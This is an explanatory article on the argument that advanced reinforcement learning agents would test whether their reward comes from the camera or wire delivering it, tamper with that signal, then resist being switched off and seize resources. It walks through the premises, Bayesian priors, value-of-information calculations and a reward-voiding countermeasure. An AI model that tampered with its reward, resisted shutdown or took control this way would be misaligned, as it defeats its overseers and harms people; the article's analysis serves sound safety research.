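# Whether advanced reinforcement learning agents would form hypotheses about their reward and run costly experiments to test them

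## The argument that an advanced agent would test where its reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns to keep a numerical score, called the reward, as high as it can. The agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. The method has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, and developers also use it to train chatbots to give answers that people rate well.

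One argument for extinction risk from AI starts from the fact that, outside a game, a reinforcement learning agent has to learn what its reward depends on. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would consider more than one hypothesis about what that is. It would run an experiment and learn that it gets more reward by controlling the reward signal. It would then interfere with the process that delivers its reward and seize the power it needed to keep control of it. Cohen was a doctoral student in engineering at Oxford, where he worked with Osborne, and Hutter had earlier written *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of ideal agents.

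The worry that a capable agent might pursue its reward signal instead of its task predates the 2022 article. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) asked whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. Arbital's *Environmental goals* discusses designers who want an apricot on a plate and use a reward button to get it, when an advanced agent would have other ways of producing the same signal. The 2022 article adds the agent's uncertainty about where its reward comes from. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen maintained that earlier arguments had missed how two rival accounts of reward can both be viable at the start. The agent would then investigate which account is right, and the conclusion depends on how it does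 so. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) cite the article in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*.

### Known and unknown environments

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's popular account of the argument in The Conversation, traces the reinforcement learning problem to 1933. That year, the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to successive patients so as to cure the most people. Choosing a treatment is the action and a cure is the reward. The problem is difficult because the doctor must learn which treatment works while patients already depend on the choice. According to the statistician Peter Whittle, it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

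An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has seen so far. A world model is a hypothesis that predicts which observations and rewards follow from which actions. Before acting, an agent with a world model can work out what reward the model predicts for each course of action and choose the one with the highest.

In chess, programmers can write the world model themselves because the rules fix what every move does, so the program only has to find good play. Cohen prefers the term "optimal control" for systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, though he grants that the fit is imperfect because AlphaGo does not know what its opponent will play. Nobody has such a model of the real world, so an agent that works there has to learn the effects of its actions from experience, including their effect on its reward. According to Cohen, quoted in the University of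 Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the key insight was that advanced agents will have to question how their rewards depend on their actions, and that if people can work out some possible answers, a very advanced agent should notice them too.

### The magic box and the sheet of paper

Suppose a magic box always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means as good as it could be. The box's owner wants an AI to improve the world, so she points a camera at the display and has a character-recognition program read the number and send it to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward.

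The magic makes the measure perfect by assumption, which removes a familiar problem. In many accounts of misbehaving agents, the designers chose a bad measure, as in the video game where a boat collected items instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming, a term Cohen dislikes because it suggests that more careful designers could avoid the trouble. Here, the remaining source of trouble is the machinery that carries the measure to the agent.

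Developers might try to replace the number with an instruction, in words, to make the world better. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing way to turn such a sentence into a program that selects actions as its author intended, though he did not claim it was impossible. Language models now routinely act on written instructions, which weakens his objection as a claim about what software can do. The argument about reward still mostly holds, because developers train these models partly on human ratings, which reach the model through a physical process just as the box's number does.

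After a while, the agent can explain its past rewards with more than one model. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera captures. (The names refer to distance from the agent's own computation.) Other models equate reward with something further along the same chain, such as the number sent down the wire after the recognition program has run. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so the distal and proximal models have predicted every past reward equally well. The odds between them therefore remain at the agent's prior odds, the ones it assigned before seeing any rewards, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change them.

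The agent can distinguish the two models only when the number on the box differs from the number the camera records. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent arranges for a sheet of paper reading 0.9 to hang in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The camera records the number on the paper, the program passes it on, and the agent receives 0.9. This reward does not match the number on the box, so the distal model is false.

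This result follows from the wiring, because whatever the camera reads becomes the reward. A model on which reward equals the number in the wire also predicted 0.9, so the test with the paper cannot distinguish it from the camera model. But every model consistent with the result places the source of reward somewhere in the delivery machinery, which is all the argument requires. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that the agent may suppose the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and that no observation can refute this. Another version of the abstract describes an agent that can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to.

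One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the designers could hold paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those readings do not count. Cohen answered that the correction also needs a physical form, such as a button that marks a reward as void. A slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees except while someone is pressing the button, then fits everything the agent has seen. Enough such complications might make the proximal model so unwieldy that the agent never gives it serious weight, and Cohen said he would like people to find out whether that could work. This would lower the agent's prior for the proximal model, but the evidence would still fit both models.

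The argument also applies beyond the box example. The University of Oxford summary describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a human smile. The equivalent experiment is to glue a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. The article extends the point to assistance games, in which an agent has no reward signal and infers its goal from what people do. The agent could interpret a person's recorded actions as attempts to bring about good results, or as attempts to get human-like actions entered into the machine, which her actions also reliably achieved. Cohen thinks an agent might more plausibly rule out the second, proximal interpretation beforehand here than with reward.

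### The six premises

The argument rests on six assumptions, paraphrased below. Cohen numbers and defends each one in a forum essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that talks with depressed patients. It could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it could guess at least as well what lies behind a patient's depression and what might relieve it.
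2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. It would skip a test if it cared about only the next five rewards and thought one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other. With a long future ahead and two comparably plausible hypotheses, it would run a cheap one.
3. The agent's prior is not so heavily tilted towards the distal model that it dismisses the proximal model without evidence. Cohen accepts that this premise would probably fail for a program that has only ever seen chessboards, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a story about a planet, a computer and a memory cell.
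4. An experiment that would tell the two models apart is possible, and it costs little according to either of them.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it. The achievement that matters is taking over the world, or at least enough of its infrastructure that people could not intervene.
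6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, where winning is possible at all. The weaker player in this case is humanity.

Premises 1 and 3 ensure that the agent considers both models. Premises 2 and 4 give it a reason to test them, and the test has the same result as the paper test. From then on, the agent rates its actions by their effect on what the camera sees. This need not have harmed anyone so far, because a machine that has covered its own camera with paper no longer works properly and its owner will switch it off.

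That prospect connects the first four premises to the last two. An agent with a long horizon, which counts rewards far into the future, loses nearly all of them if its owner switches it off next week. Under the proximal model, its best plan is to make sure that nobody can. The plan has no natural stopping point, because some risk to the camera always remains and more energy can always reduce it. Cohen imagines an agent that could raise its chance of perfect reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ by building a defence against comets. Nothing in its objective would count against using the resources. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter describe the agent using all available energy to secure a fortress around its camera, while people need some of that energy to grow food. Under premise 5, such a takeover is possible for the agent, and under premise 6, it would defeat anyone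 who resisted.

"Sufficiently advanced" here refers to a very high level of capability. The forum essay defines a dangerously advanced AI as one that could take over the world if it wanted to. Cohen neither claims nor expects that a merely human-level system would pose this danger, except by helping to build more advanced ones. He told Hear This Idea that a dangerously advanced agent might plausibly be another 80 years away, though he did not think that particularly likely.

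Cohen presents the conclusion as conditional on all six premises. He said in the interview that the argument puts our uncertainty about the future into its premises. Several of them contain a "probably" or a "likely", so someone could accept all six and still be uncertain of the conclusion. If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of holding for a particular agent, independently of the rest, the chance of all six holding would be about 53 per cent.

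The essay's estimate has a different structure, because a single agent that satisfies all six premises could be enough. Cohen wrote the essay for a prize competition on the risks of AI and deliberately erred towards optimism in his figures. They concern the agents that developers would run if they made no special effort to break the argument. He gives a 10 per cent chance that premise 1 fails for at least 5 per cent of those agents, a 40 per cent chance that premise 2 fails for at least 40 per cent of them, and a 30 per cent chance that premise 4 fails for at least 30 per cent. He also gives a 10 per cent chance that every one of the agents violates at least one premise. After adding the chances that laws, enforcement or restraint keep such agents from running at all, he puts the chance of survival at no more than 61 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgements, not based on data,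 and are useful mainly for showing where he thinks the argument is weakest.

This section covers premises 1, 2 and 4, which describe the agent as an investigator. A designer could try to build an agent for which premise 2 or premise 4 is false. Cohen himself has constructed, in theory, a pessimistic agent for which premise 2 fails. Premise 4 is doubtful for an agent that counts only the rewards of the next few steps, because any experiment would take up a larger share of that period.

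Premise 1 is about what an advanced agent will do, not just what it could do, and the "dynamics" of an environment include how it produces reward. Accepting the premise in Cohen's sense therefore means accepting that the agent deliberately models where its reward comes from. His main support for this is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to find out what earns points and the remaining rounds to earn them. A program that only plays chess can win without this habit. Cohen adds in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that an agent that had found this strategy effective in new games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there too. The essay offers only reasoning to support this prediction about how a learned habit spreads to other settings.

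## Forming and weighing explanations of reward

Premise 1 requires the agent's hypotheses to include the proximal model, and Premise 3 requires the agent to find that model likely enough to be worth testing. Probability theory shows how an agent could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of world models to which it can give nonzero probability. Its prior divides the probability among those models. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For two models, the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened.

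Suppose the agent starts with odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the distal model, a probability of about 97 per cent. It hangs up the sheet reading 0.9 while the box shows 0.6. Suppose also that, to allow for faulty equipment, the distal model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a reward of 0.9, while the proximal model assigns it 0.99. The reward is 0.9, so the odds become 32 × 0.001 to 1 × 0.99, or roughly 1 to 31, and the probability of the distal model falls to about 3 per cent after one test.

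The agent can also use a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all its models, weighting each by the model's probability. Before the test, the mixture predicts a reward of about 0.609 with the paper in place. A model with a probability of zero contributes nothing to the mixture, and no evidence can raise its probability, because zero times anything is zero.

### Hutter's ideal agent

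Hutter's theory of ideal agents starts from an agent that already knows its environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he splits each input into an ordinary observation and a reward, both supplied by the environment. The agent knows the true probability of every input after every sequence of actions, and it acts to maximize the expected sum of future rewards. It treats its complete history as its current state, so, according to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the theory does not have to assume that the environment is stationary or fully observable.

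AIXI, Hutter's agent for unknown environments, replaces the true probabilities with a Bayesian mixture over every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The proximal model is in this class because a program could simulate a room, a box, a camera and a sheet of paper, and return whatever number the camera records. Every model in the class gets a positive weight, so AIXI includes this one without needing a creative step to generate it.

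In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Hutter include the reward signal in the perception that the environment generates, and they observe that a successful agent must learn what to do to get reward. An AIXI-like agent therefore predicts its reward the same way it predicts the weather.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute the sum over all programs. A real agent either has a restricted hypothesis class or searches only a small part of a rich one. Either limit can exclude the proximal model. Suppose an agent's models all make reward a function of the number on the box, plus noise. The agent has no reason to hang up the paper, since all its models predict a reward of about 0.6 if it does. If a sheet of paper fell across the lens and the reward came out at 0.9, Bayes' rule would only shift probability towards the models with more noise.

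*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025), an essay on the limits of learning from observation, makes a general version of this point. Two worlds that look identical to an observer can respond differently to an intervention, and an agent with a fixed hypothesis space may be unable to find some of its own errors. People sometimes overcome this limit by inventing a new kind of explanation. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that a sufficiently advanced agent could do so too.

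### Three readings of premise 1

The phrase "at least human-level hypothesis generation" could support the claim that the agent could form the proximal model, that it does form it, or that it uses it to choose actions. An agent might explain reward tampering well when asked but never consider the possibility while working. It might also consider the possibility and act no differently.

Premise 1 is about what the agent will do, so Cohen has ruled out the weakest reading. He told a reader of his essay that he regretted not wording the premise more clearly.

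Cohen infers that because people came up with the proximal model, an agent at least as good at forming hypotheses would presumably do so too. This inference still has a gap, because "at least as good" describes overall performance. A chemist may be better than her colleague at explaining failed reactions and still miss an explanation that he would have found. The inference is more secure if the proximal model is easy to find, and it probably is, because anyone who knows that a camera delivers the number will soon wonder what happens if something blocks the camera.

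Whether the agent acts on the hypothesis is more contentious. A commenter on the essay described a monk who correctly believes that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses them because he does not want to become a person who pursues them. The monk has accurately modelled the source of his reward but does not seek reward.

Cohen replied that an agent that uses reward to refine its idea of success, and then pursues success, is deliberately optimising reward, whatever its ultimate reason. The commenter objected that someone who loves a video game does not want points that come from cheating. She behaves like a reward maximiser only if we define her reward as the points she would have had without the cheat. That definition comes close to the distal model. She wouldn't change her behaviour if she learned that the console also counts points from a cheat code, because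 she never ranked her actions by what the console records.

By definition, AIXI ranks its actions by predicted reward, so any hypothesis it forms about its reward also guides its actions. A trained agent could form such a hypothesis without using it to choose actions, and whether it does either depends on what training produces. Cohen's argument that a capable agent must do both rests on the video game example.

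### Learning what scores in unfamiliar games

In a simple version of the video-game example, suppose the agent plays each new game 50 times. Each game uses one of four equally likely scoring rules, and only the score reveals which one. Playing to the right rule earns 1 point, and playing to a wrong one earns nothing. A policy that ignores its score averages 12.5 points over the 50 plays. A policy that tries the rules in turn and stays with the one that scores wastes 1.5 plays on average, so it averages 48.5 points. No policy can average more than 12.5 points in this game unless its earlier rewards influence its later play.

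This conclusion holds for any method of training. Cohen told Hear This Idea that even if someone found a good policy by randomly mutating programs, that policy would still work out what it needs to accomplish as it runs. He allowed that a player who has seen many games can guess that a shiny, round, yellow object is a coin, and that sometimes one hypothesis is so much better than the rest that no testing is necessary.

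Cohen had put the example to critics who denied that successful policies must consider models of where reward comes from. They answered that people start a new game with expectations about what counts as success and then adjust them. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he replies that this is the same procedure as asking what causes reward and then doing it, since reward is the measure of success in the example.

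The game with four rules, however, is too easy to settle the matter. A program that repeats what scored and otherwise tries the next thing earns the full 48.5 points, yet it has no hypotheses in any interesting sense. If 20 yes-or-no features determine what scores, there are about a million possible rules, far too many to try one at a time in 50 plays. A policy could still find the right rule in about 20 plays if each play divided the remaining rules roughly in half. To choose such plays, it must do something equivalent to keeping track of which rules are still possible, so Cohen's argument is convincing for complicated games.

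Developers now build training tasks with a similar structure. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes environments in which a policy has a limited number of turns to act on a system with hidden dynamics, and may have to use some of them to gather information. To act effectively, the policy needs a useful proxy for the dynamics but does not need to reconstruct the underlying mathematical model.

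That qualification matters for the proximal model because all of the million rules concern events inside the game. A player could become excellent at choosing among them without ever considering that the score is also a number in the console's memory, or that someone might change it by tampering with the console. The example shows that success can require an agent to ask what produces reward, but not how far along the chain from the game to the score the agent will look for the answer.

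### What a capable policy must contain

*General agents contain world models*, a Google DeepMind paper by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), proves that, under the following conditions, an agent cannot become generally capable without learning how its environment works.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the whole state. Its goals are instructions such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in this state at the next step", which can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The proof makes no assumption about the agent's design, training or rationality.

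Anyone who can query such a policy can then estimate the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a transition has a probability of 0.3 and the agent performs optimally on goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.065. At a depth of 10,001, it is at most 0.0065.

The method uses the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often a lever opens a door. She gives the agent the goal of pulling the lever 20 times and having the door open either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these alternatives. If the true probability is 0.35, the door has about a 42 per cent chance of opening at most 6 times and a 60 per cent chance of opening at most 7 times. An optimal agent will therefore choose "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7 onwards.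 Without the agent stating a probability, the investigator can infer from this switch that the expected number of openings is about 7 in 20.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. The recovered model's average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

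Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent has to reach every goal immediately after its first action, it can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. This weakens Cohen's argument only slightly, because the argument concerns agents that plan over a long period.

The theorem supports premise 1 only in part, because its environment has no reward. The investigator gives the agent each goal as a formula, so the agent doesn't have to infer the goal. What the agent must have learned also depends on what the states include. If they describe only rooms and levers, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about cameras. If they include the camera's reading and a sheet of paper, and the agent can achieve any goal stated in those terms, it must have learned that hanging up the paper changes the reading. *An Introduction to World Models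 for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

According to Richens and colleagues, when two features of the environment occur at the same moment, an agent can also achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other. The number on the box and the number in the camera could be two such features. An agent that always finds them equal can predict both without a view on which depends on the other, until its tasks require it to separate them.

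Richens and colleagues proved that the policy encodes a world model, but they say explicitly that they did not prove that the agent plans with it. A policy could contain everything needed to predict the outcome of the paper test and never use that information when choosing actions.

In the real world, an agent sees only part of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to that case and to policies that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The extension assumes that goals refer to the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. An agent observes its reward signal, so the extended theorem does not guarantee that an agent trained to get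 high rewards knows what produces them. The result might also fail if delay were penalized, since the optimal policy in the proof mostly wanders at random until it reaches its goal.

An agent with broad abilities in a world of cameras and computers would therefore have to know a good deal about how they behave, which makes the proximal model easy to form. Neither the theorem nor the video games show that the agent would apply that knowledge to its own reward.

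### Description length as a prior

Suppose the agent has formed both models. Premise 3 concerns the odds it gives them before any test. Cohen judges those odds by how much each model has to specify. The standard way to make this exact is to write each model as a computer program and count its length in bits. A program of L bits gets a prior weight of 2^−L, the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. These weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another.

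Each extra bit halves a model's weight, so small differences in length produce large differences in odds.

| Extra bits in the proximal model | Prior odds against it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million to 1 |
| 30 | about 1 billion to 1 |

Cohen used the example of a hypothesis with odds of a billion to one against it, which an agent with a short horizon should not bother to test. Those odds correspond to only 30 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text.

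A model's length also depends on the programming language. A built-in command for "what the camera sees" shortens the proximal model, while one for "the number on the box" shortens the distal model. Converting programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little once the agent has a lot of evidence that distinguishes the models. Before the paper test, the agent has no such evidence, so a 30-bit difference due to the choice of language could decide whether premise 3 holds. In a trained agent, the architecture and earlier training play the role of the language, because they make some things easier to represent than others. Nobody has measured which of the two models of reward is easier for such an agent to represent.

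### Chess and the world outside it

Premise 3 would fail badly for Cohen's agent that has only ever played chess, because the proximal model has a much longer description than the distal one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the distal model of the game takes 2,000 bits and that the proximal model needs another million to describe the world outside the game. The prior odds against the proximal model are then 2 to the power of 1,000,000, a number with more than 300,000 digits. A rational agent would spend no time on it. AIXI would be in the same position if it had seen only chessboards, even though its hypothesis class includes the proximal model.

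An assistant that works in the real world has a different problem, because any model that predicts its observations must already describe rooms, people, cameras and computers. If that description takes a million bits, the distal and proximal models both include those bits, so they cancel out of the odds. The models differ only in how they pick out the quantity that equals reward. If the distal model needs 20 more bits to pick out the number on the box and the proximal model needs 25 to pick out the number in the camera, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the distal model. This gives the proximal model a prior probability of about 3 per cent, as in the calculation at the start of this section.

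The proximal model could even be the shorter one for an agent that understands machines very well. Such an agent knows that the camera will record 0.9 with the paper in place and that the wire will carry that value. To predict a reward of 0.6, the distal model needs an extra rule by which the reward bypasses the wire. But an agent that knows its own wiring in such detail could work out the result of the paper test without running it. The experiment is useful to an agent whose understanding of machines lies between this agent's and the chess player's, so that it takes the proximal model seriously but does not yet know that it is true.

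Cohen expects most advanced agents to model the real world. He grants that some useful work takes place in small artificial worlds, such as AlphaTensor's search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Those cases depend on a person noticing that the solution to a small problem would be valuable outside it. He argues that an AI advanced enough to be dangerous could find such problems itself, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one. He also expects developers to supply ready-made world models that many agents build on. An agent that starts with one already has most of what it needs for the proximal model, so that model's length counts less against it.

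Cohen compares discarding the proximal model without evidence to dogmatism in people. An agent that did this would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, and so be less competent. This seems right for an agent that tends to dismiss unfamiliar ideas in general, but the argument is weaker if designers could make an agent dogmatic about only this question. In deliberately optimistic estimates, Cohen gives a 25 per cent chance that premise 3 fails for at least 35 per cent of the relevant agents, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent.

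### Marking some rewards as invalid

The proposal to hold up paper during training and press a button that voids the resulting rewards is an attempt to make the agent selectively dogmatic in this way. Its effect depends on what the button does to the agent's data.

Cohen told Hear This Idea that if pressing the button deletes the reward, the agent has no data for those moments, so any prediction about them is acceptable. The original proximal model, in which reward always equals the camera's number, still fits as well as before. If the agent instead learns from the button press that its reward was not 0.9, the original proximal model is false and needs an exception for moments when someone is pressing the button. The distal model needs no change because it never predicted 0.9.

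If the exception takes 10 bits to write, the odds against the proximal model rise by a factor of 1,024, from 32 to 1 to about 33,000 to 1. That might be enough to deter an agent with a short horizon. The designers cannot raise the odds further by pressing the button more often, because the same 10 bits cover every press. They also have to avoid pressing it while the camera has a clear view of the box, because then the distal model also makes a wrong prediction and needs its own exception.

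To reach a billion to one, the designers would need further exceptions that no short rule covers. They could add a second button, a spoken code word or a coloured light, each with its own conditions. Cohen expected a single button to make the proximal model only a bit more complex. Even with several signals, "what the camera sees, unless one of these signals is on" is a fairly short description.

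## What information is worth to an agent

An agent that thinks the proximal model is unlikely may still have reason to test it, if the answer would be useful enough. Premise 2 assumes that an advanced agent would weigh that usefulness against what it would lose by running the test. Decision theory has a standard method for this, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard developed in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

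### Choosing before and after a result

Suppose an agent must choose an action a without knowing which hypothesis h is true. It gives each hypothesis a probability P(h), and u(a, h) is the reward it would get from a if h were true. If it has to choose now, the most it can expect is

V₀ = maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h).

If it first sees the result e of an experiment, it can choose a different action for each result. Before it knows which result will come, it expects

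V₁ = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h).

The value of information is V₁ − V₀, where V₀ is the reward the agent expects if it acts on what it already knows, and V₁ is the reward it expects if it sees the experiment's result before acting. This value doesn't include the reward the agent gives up to run the experiment, so an agent that maximises expected reward runs the experiment when the value is greater than that loss.

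Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 a day from its ordinary task. It could instead tamper with its camera, which would earn 1.0 a day if the proximal model is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability p, it expects to earn p a day from tampering. Without more information, it therefore does the task as long as p is below 0.6.

After a conclusive test, the agent could tamper if the proximal model is true and return to the task if it is false. If p is the probability that the model is true, the agent would then expect a reward of 0.6 + 0.4p a day, which is 0.4p more than it would earn from the task alone. Over the H days left after the test, the gain is 0.4pH. The test takes one day, during which the agent forgoes the 0.6 it would have earned from the task. The test is therefore worth running when H is greater than 1.5/p.

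| Probability of the proximal model | Days that must remain after the test |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 3 |
| 1 in 33 | about 50 |
| 0.01 | more than 150 |
| 1 in 32,769 | about 49,000 (135 years) |
| 1 in a billion | more than 1.5 billion (4 million years) |

The second row uses the earlier prior odds of 32 to 1, and the fourth adds the button that voids rewards. In this example, adding the button raises the horizon the agent needs from about seven weeks to 135 years, which would deter many agents, but not one that counts its rewards over the next million years. By contrast, Cohen's agent that cares about only five rewards, with odds of a billion to one, would give up 0.6 for an expected gain of less than two billionths. These figures assume that the agent counts every day equally and that nobody switches it off.

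The test is most valuable when p is 0.6, where it adds 0.24 a day. Above that level, the agent would tamper without testing, and a test could only stop it from tampering in vain. The test's value falls to zero as the agent approaches certainty in either model.

A test also has no value if none of its results would change what the agent does. Suppose p is 0.01, and a weak test comes out positive every time if the proximal model is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. A positive result raises the probability to only about 50 per cent. The agent prefers tampering only when the probability is above 60 per cent, so the test is worthless on its own, however long the horizon.

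Two such tests with independent errors could raise the probability to 99 per cent. If the agent runs the second test only after a positive first result, the pair is worth running if at least about 155 days remain afterwards. An agent that judged each test separately would never run the first.

This analysis also assumes that u measures reward. If an agent instead cares about the number on the box, like the player who loves her game and does not want points from cheating, the test is worth nothing to it, even at p = 0.5 and with a million years ahead, because hanging paper in front of the camera does not change that number under either model.

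### Why free evidence does not hurt

The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should bother to make new observations when they could act on the evidence they already had. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good answered with a proof that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that follows Bayes' rule. (Utility is the general term for whatever the agent maximises, which is reward in this case.)

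Let a* be the best action without the evidence. After any result e, the agent can still choose a*, so its best choice is at least as good:

maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ E[u(a*) | e].

Averaging both sides over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, gives V₁ on the left and the ordinary expected utility of a*, which is V₀, on the right. So V₁ is at least as large as V₀, and strictly larger if some possible result would make another action better than a*.

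The guarantee holds only in expectation, according to the agent's own probabilities. A particular result can mislead the agent, and an agent with a badly mistaken prior can do worse by looking. The proof assumes that the agent has one exact probability for each hypothesis, that it will update by Bayes' rule, and that looking changes only what it knows. Without these assumptions, an agent can have good reason to refuse free evidence.

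An agent can prefer not to receive information if it has a range of probabilities instead of an exact one and judges a bet by the worst probability in that range. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and a bet that costs 0.4 pays 1 for heads. The agent would accept the bet, because it expects a profit of 0.1. It knows nothing about some unrelated claim, so it lets the probability of that claim range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both answers offers to reveal whether they match, meaning heads and true, or tails and false. If they match, the probability of heads now equals that of the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the probability of heads has the same range. After either answer, the worst probability of heads is 0, so the agent would refuse the bet and give up the profit it expected.

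Evidence can also hurt an agent if other people know the agent has it. Two shipowners might agree to share the loss if either ship sinks. But if one owner knows that the other gets early news of his ship, she will suspect that he wants the agreement because his ship has already sunk. She will refuse to sign, and both will go uninsured. Even if the news is free, he would be better off without access to it. An agent that tests its reward by holding paper in front of the camera faces a similar problem if its owner can see it doing so.

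Good's proof also assumes that thinking takes no time or computation. According to the thesis *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, one of the major problems with maximising expected utility is that it requires a prohibitive amount of computation. An agent with limited computing power may therefore sensibly leave some evidence unexamined. This limit is unlikely to stop an advanced agent from trying the paper test on a camera, because the test is easy to think through.

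### Planning for what the agent will learn

A reinforcement learning agent makes many decisions, and each can affect what it knows when it makes the next. The Bayes-adaptive decision process accounts for this by including the agent's beliefs in the state it plans over. An action then changes both the world and the agent's beliefs, the latter in ways the agent can predict on average.

In the camera example, the belief is the single number p. Let Vₙ(p) be the highest total reward the agent can expect with n days left, where V₀(p) is now zero because no days remain. On each day, it can choose among three actions:

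- The task earns 0.6 and leaves p unchanged, since both models predict the same reward. The expected total is 0.6 + Vₙ₋₁(p).
- The test earns nothing and settles the question. The expected total is (n − 1)(0.6 + 0.4p).
- Tampering earns p on average and also settles the question, because the reward is either 1.0 or 0. The expected total is p + (n − 1)(0.6 + 0.4p).

Vₙ(p) is the largest of the three, and the agent can work it out by starting from the last day and moving backwards.

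None of these expressions contains a reward for curiosity. Learning matters only because knowing which model is true lets the agent get more reward later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that AIXI may likewise explore for the value of information because its objective includes future reward. A planner of this kind does not need the exploration bonus that some designs add.

The agent loses less reward if it tampers for a day instead of running a separate test, because tampering gives the same information and earns p on average. With p = 0.5 and two days left, tampering on the first day brings an expected total reward of 1.3, against 1.2 for doing the task on both days. With p = 0.01, the advantage over the test is small, since tampering is worth trying only if more than 147.5 days remain afterwards, compared with 150 for the test. A separate test is useful when failed tampering would lose the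 agent more than one day's reward, for example because the owner would switch it off.

Timing matters too. Since the gain is proportional to the days that remain, an agent that is going to investigate should do it immediately.

Exact planning of this kind quickly becomes impossible. With two actions and two possible results at each step, an agent has about a million possible histories to consider after 10 steps and about a trillion after 20. Practical versions have to approximate, and they can lose much of the benefit. *Sophisticated Learning* (2023) describes a foraging task on a 10-by-10 grid where the resources move with the seasons, so an agent has to balance gathering food against gathering information. The algorithm it is named after builds active learning into multi-step planning. In early trials, agents using this algorithm survived 35 per cent longer on average than agents using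 Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. By definition, no agent can expect more reward than an exact Bayes-optimal one under the same prior, so the gap is probably due to the approximations or to a mismatch between the agents' assumptions and the task. It isn't evidence against exact Bayes-optimal planning.

### Would an advanced agent plan this way?

Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that normal progress in reinforcement learning seems likely to produce agents that plan rationally under uncertainty, unless someone deliberately tries to avoid it. Developers could program such planning directly, or a search through many policies could find it. He still listed it as an assumption because he thought it too bold to say that nobody would happen on a design like his pessimistic agent.

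Not every agent would give up reward to gain information. A common engineering shortcut is to find the most probable model and plan as if it were certainly true, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. An agent that does this never gives up reward for a test, because it plans as if it already knew the answer. It can still learn from surprises it happens to encounter.

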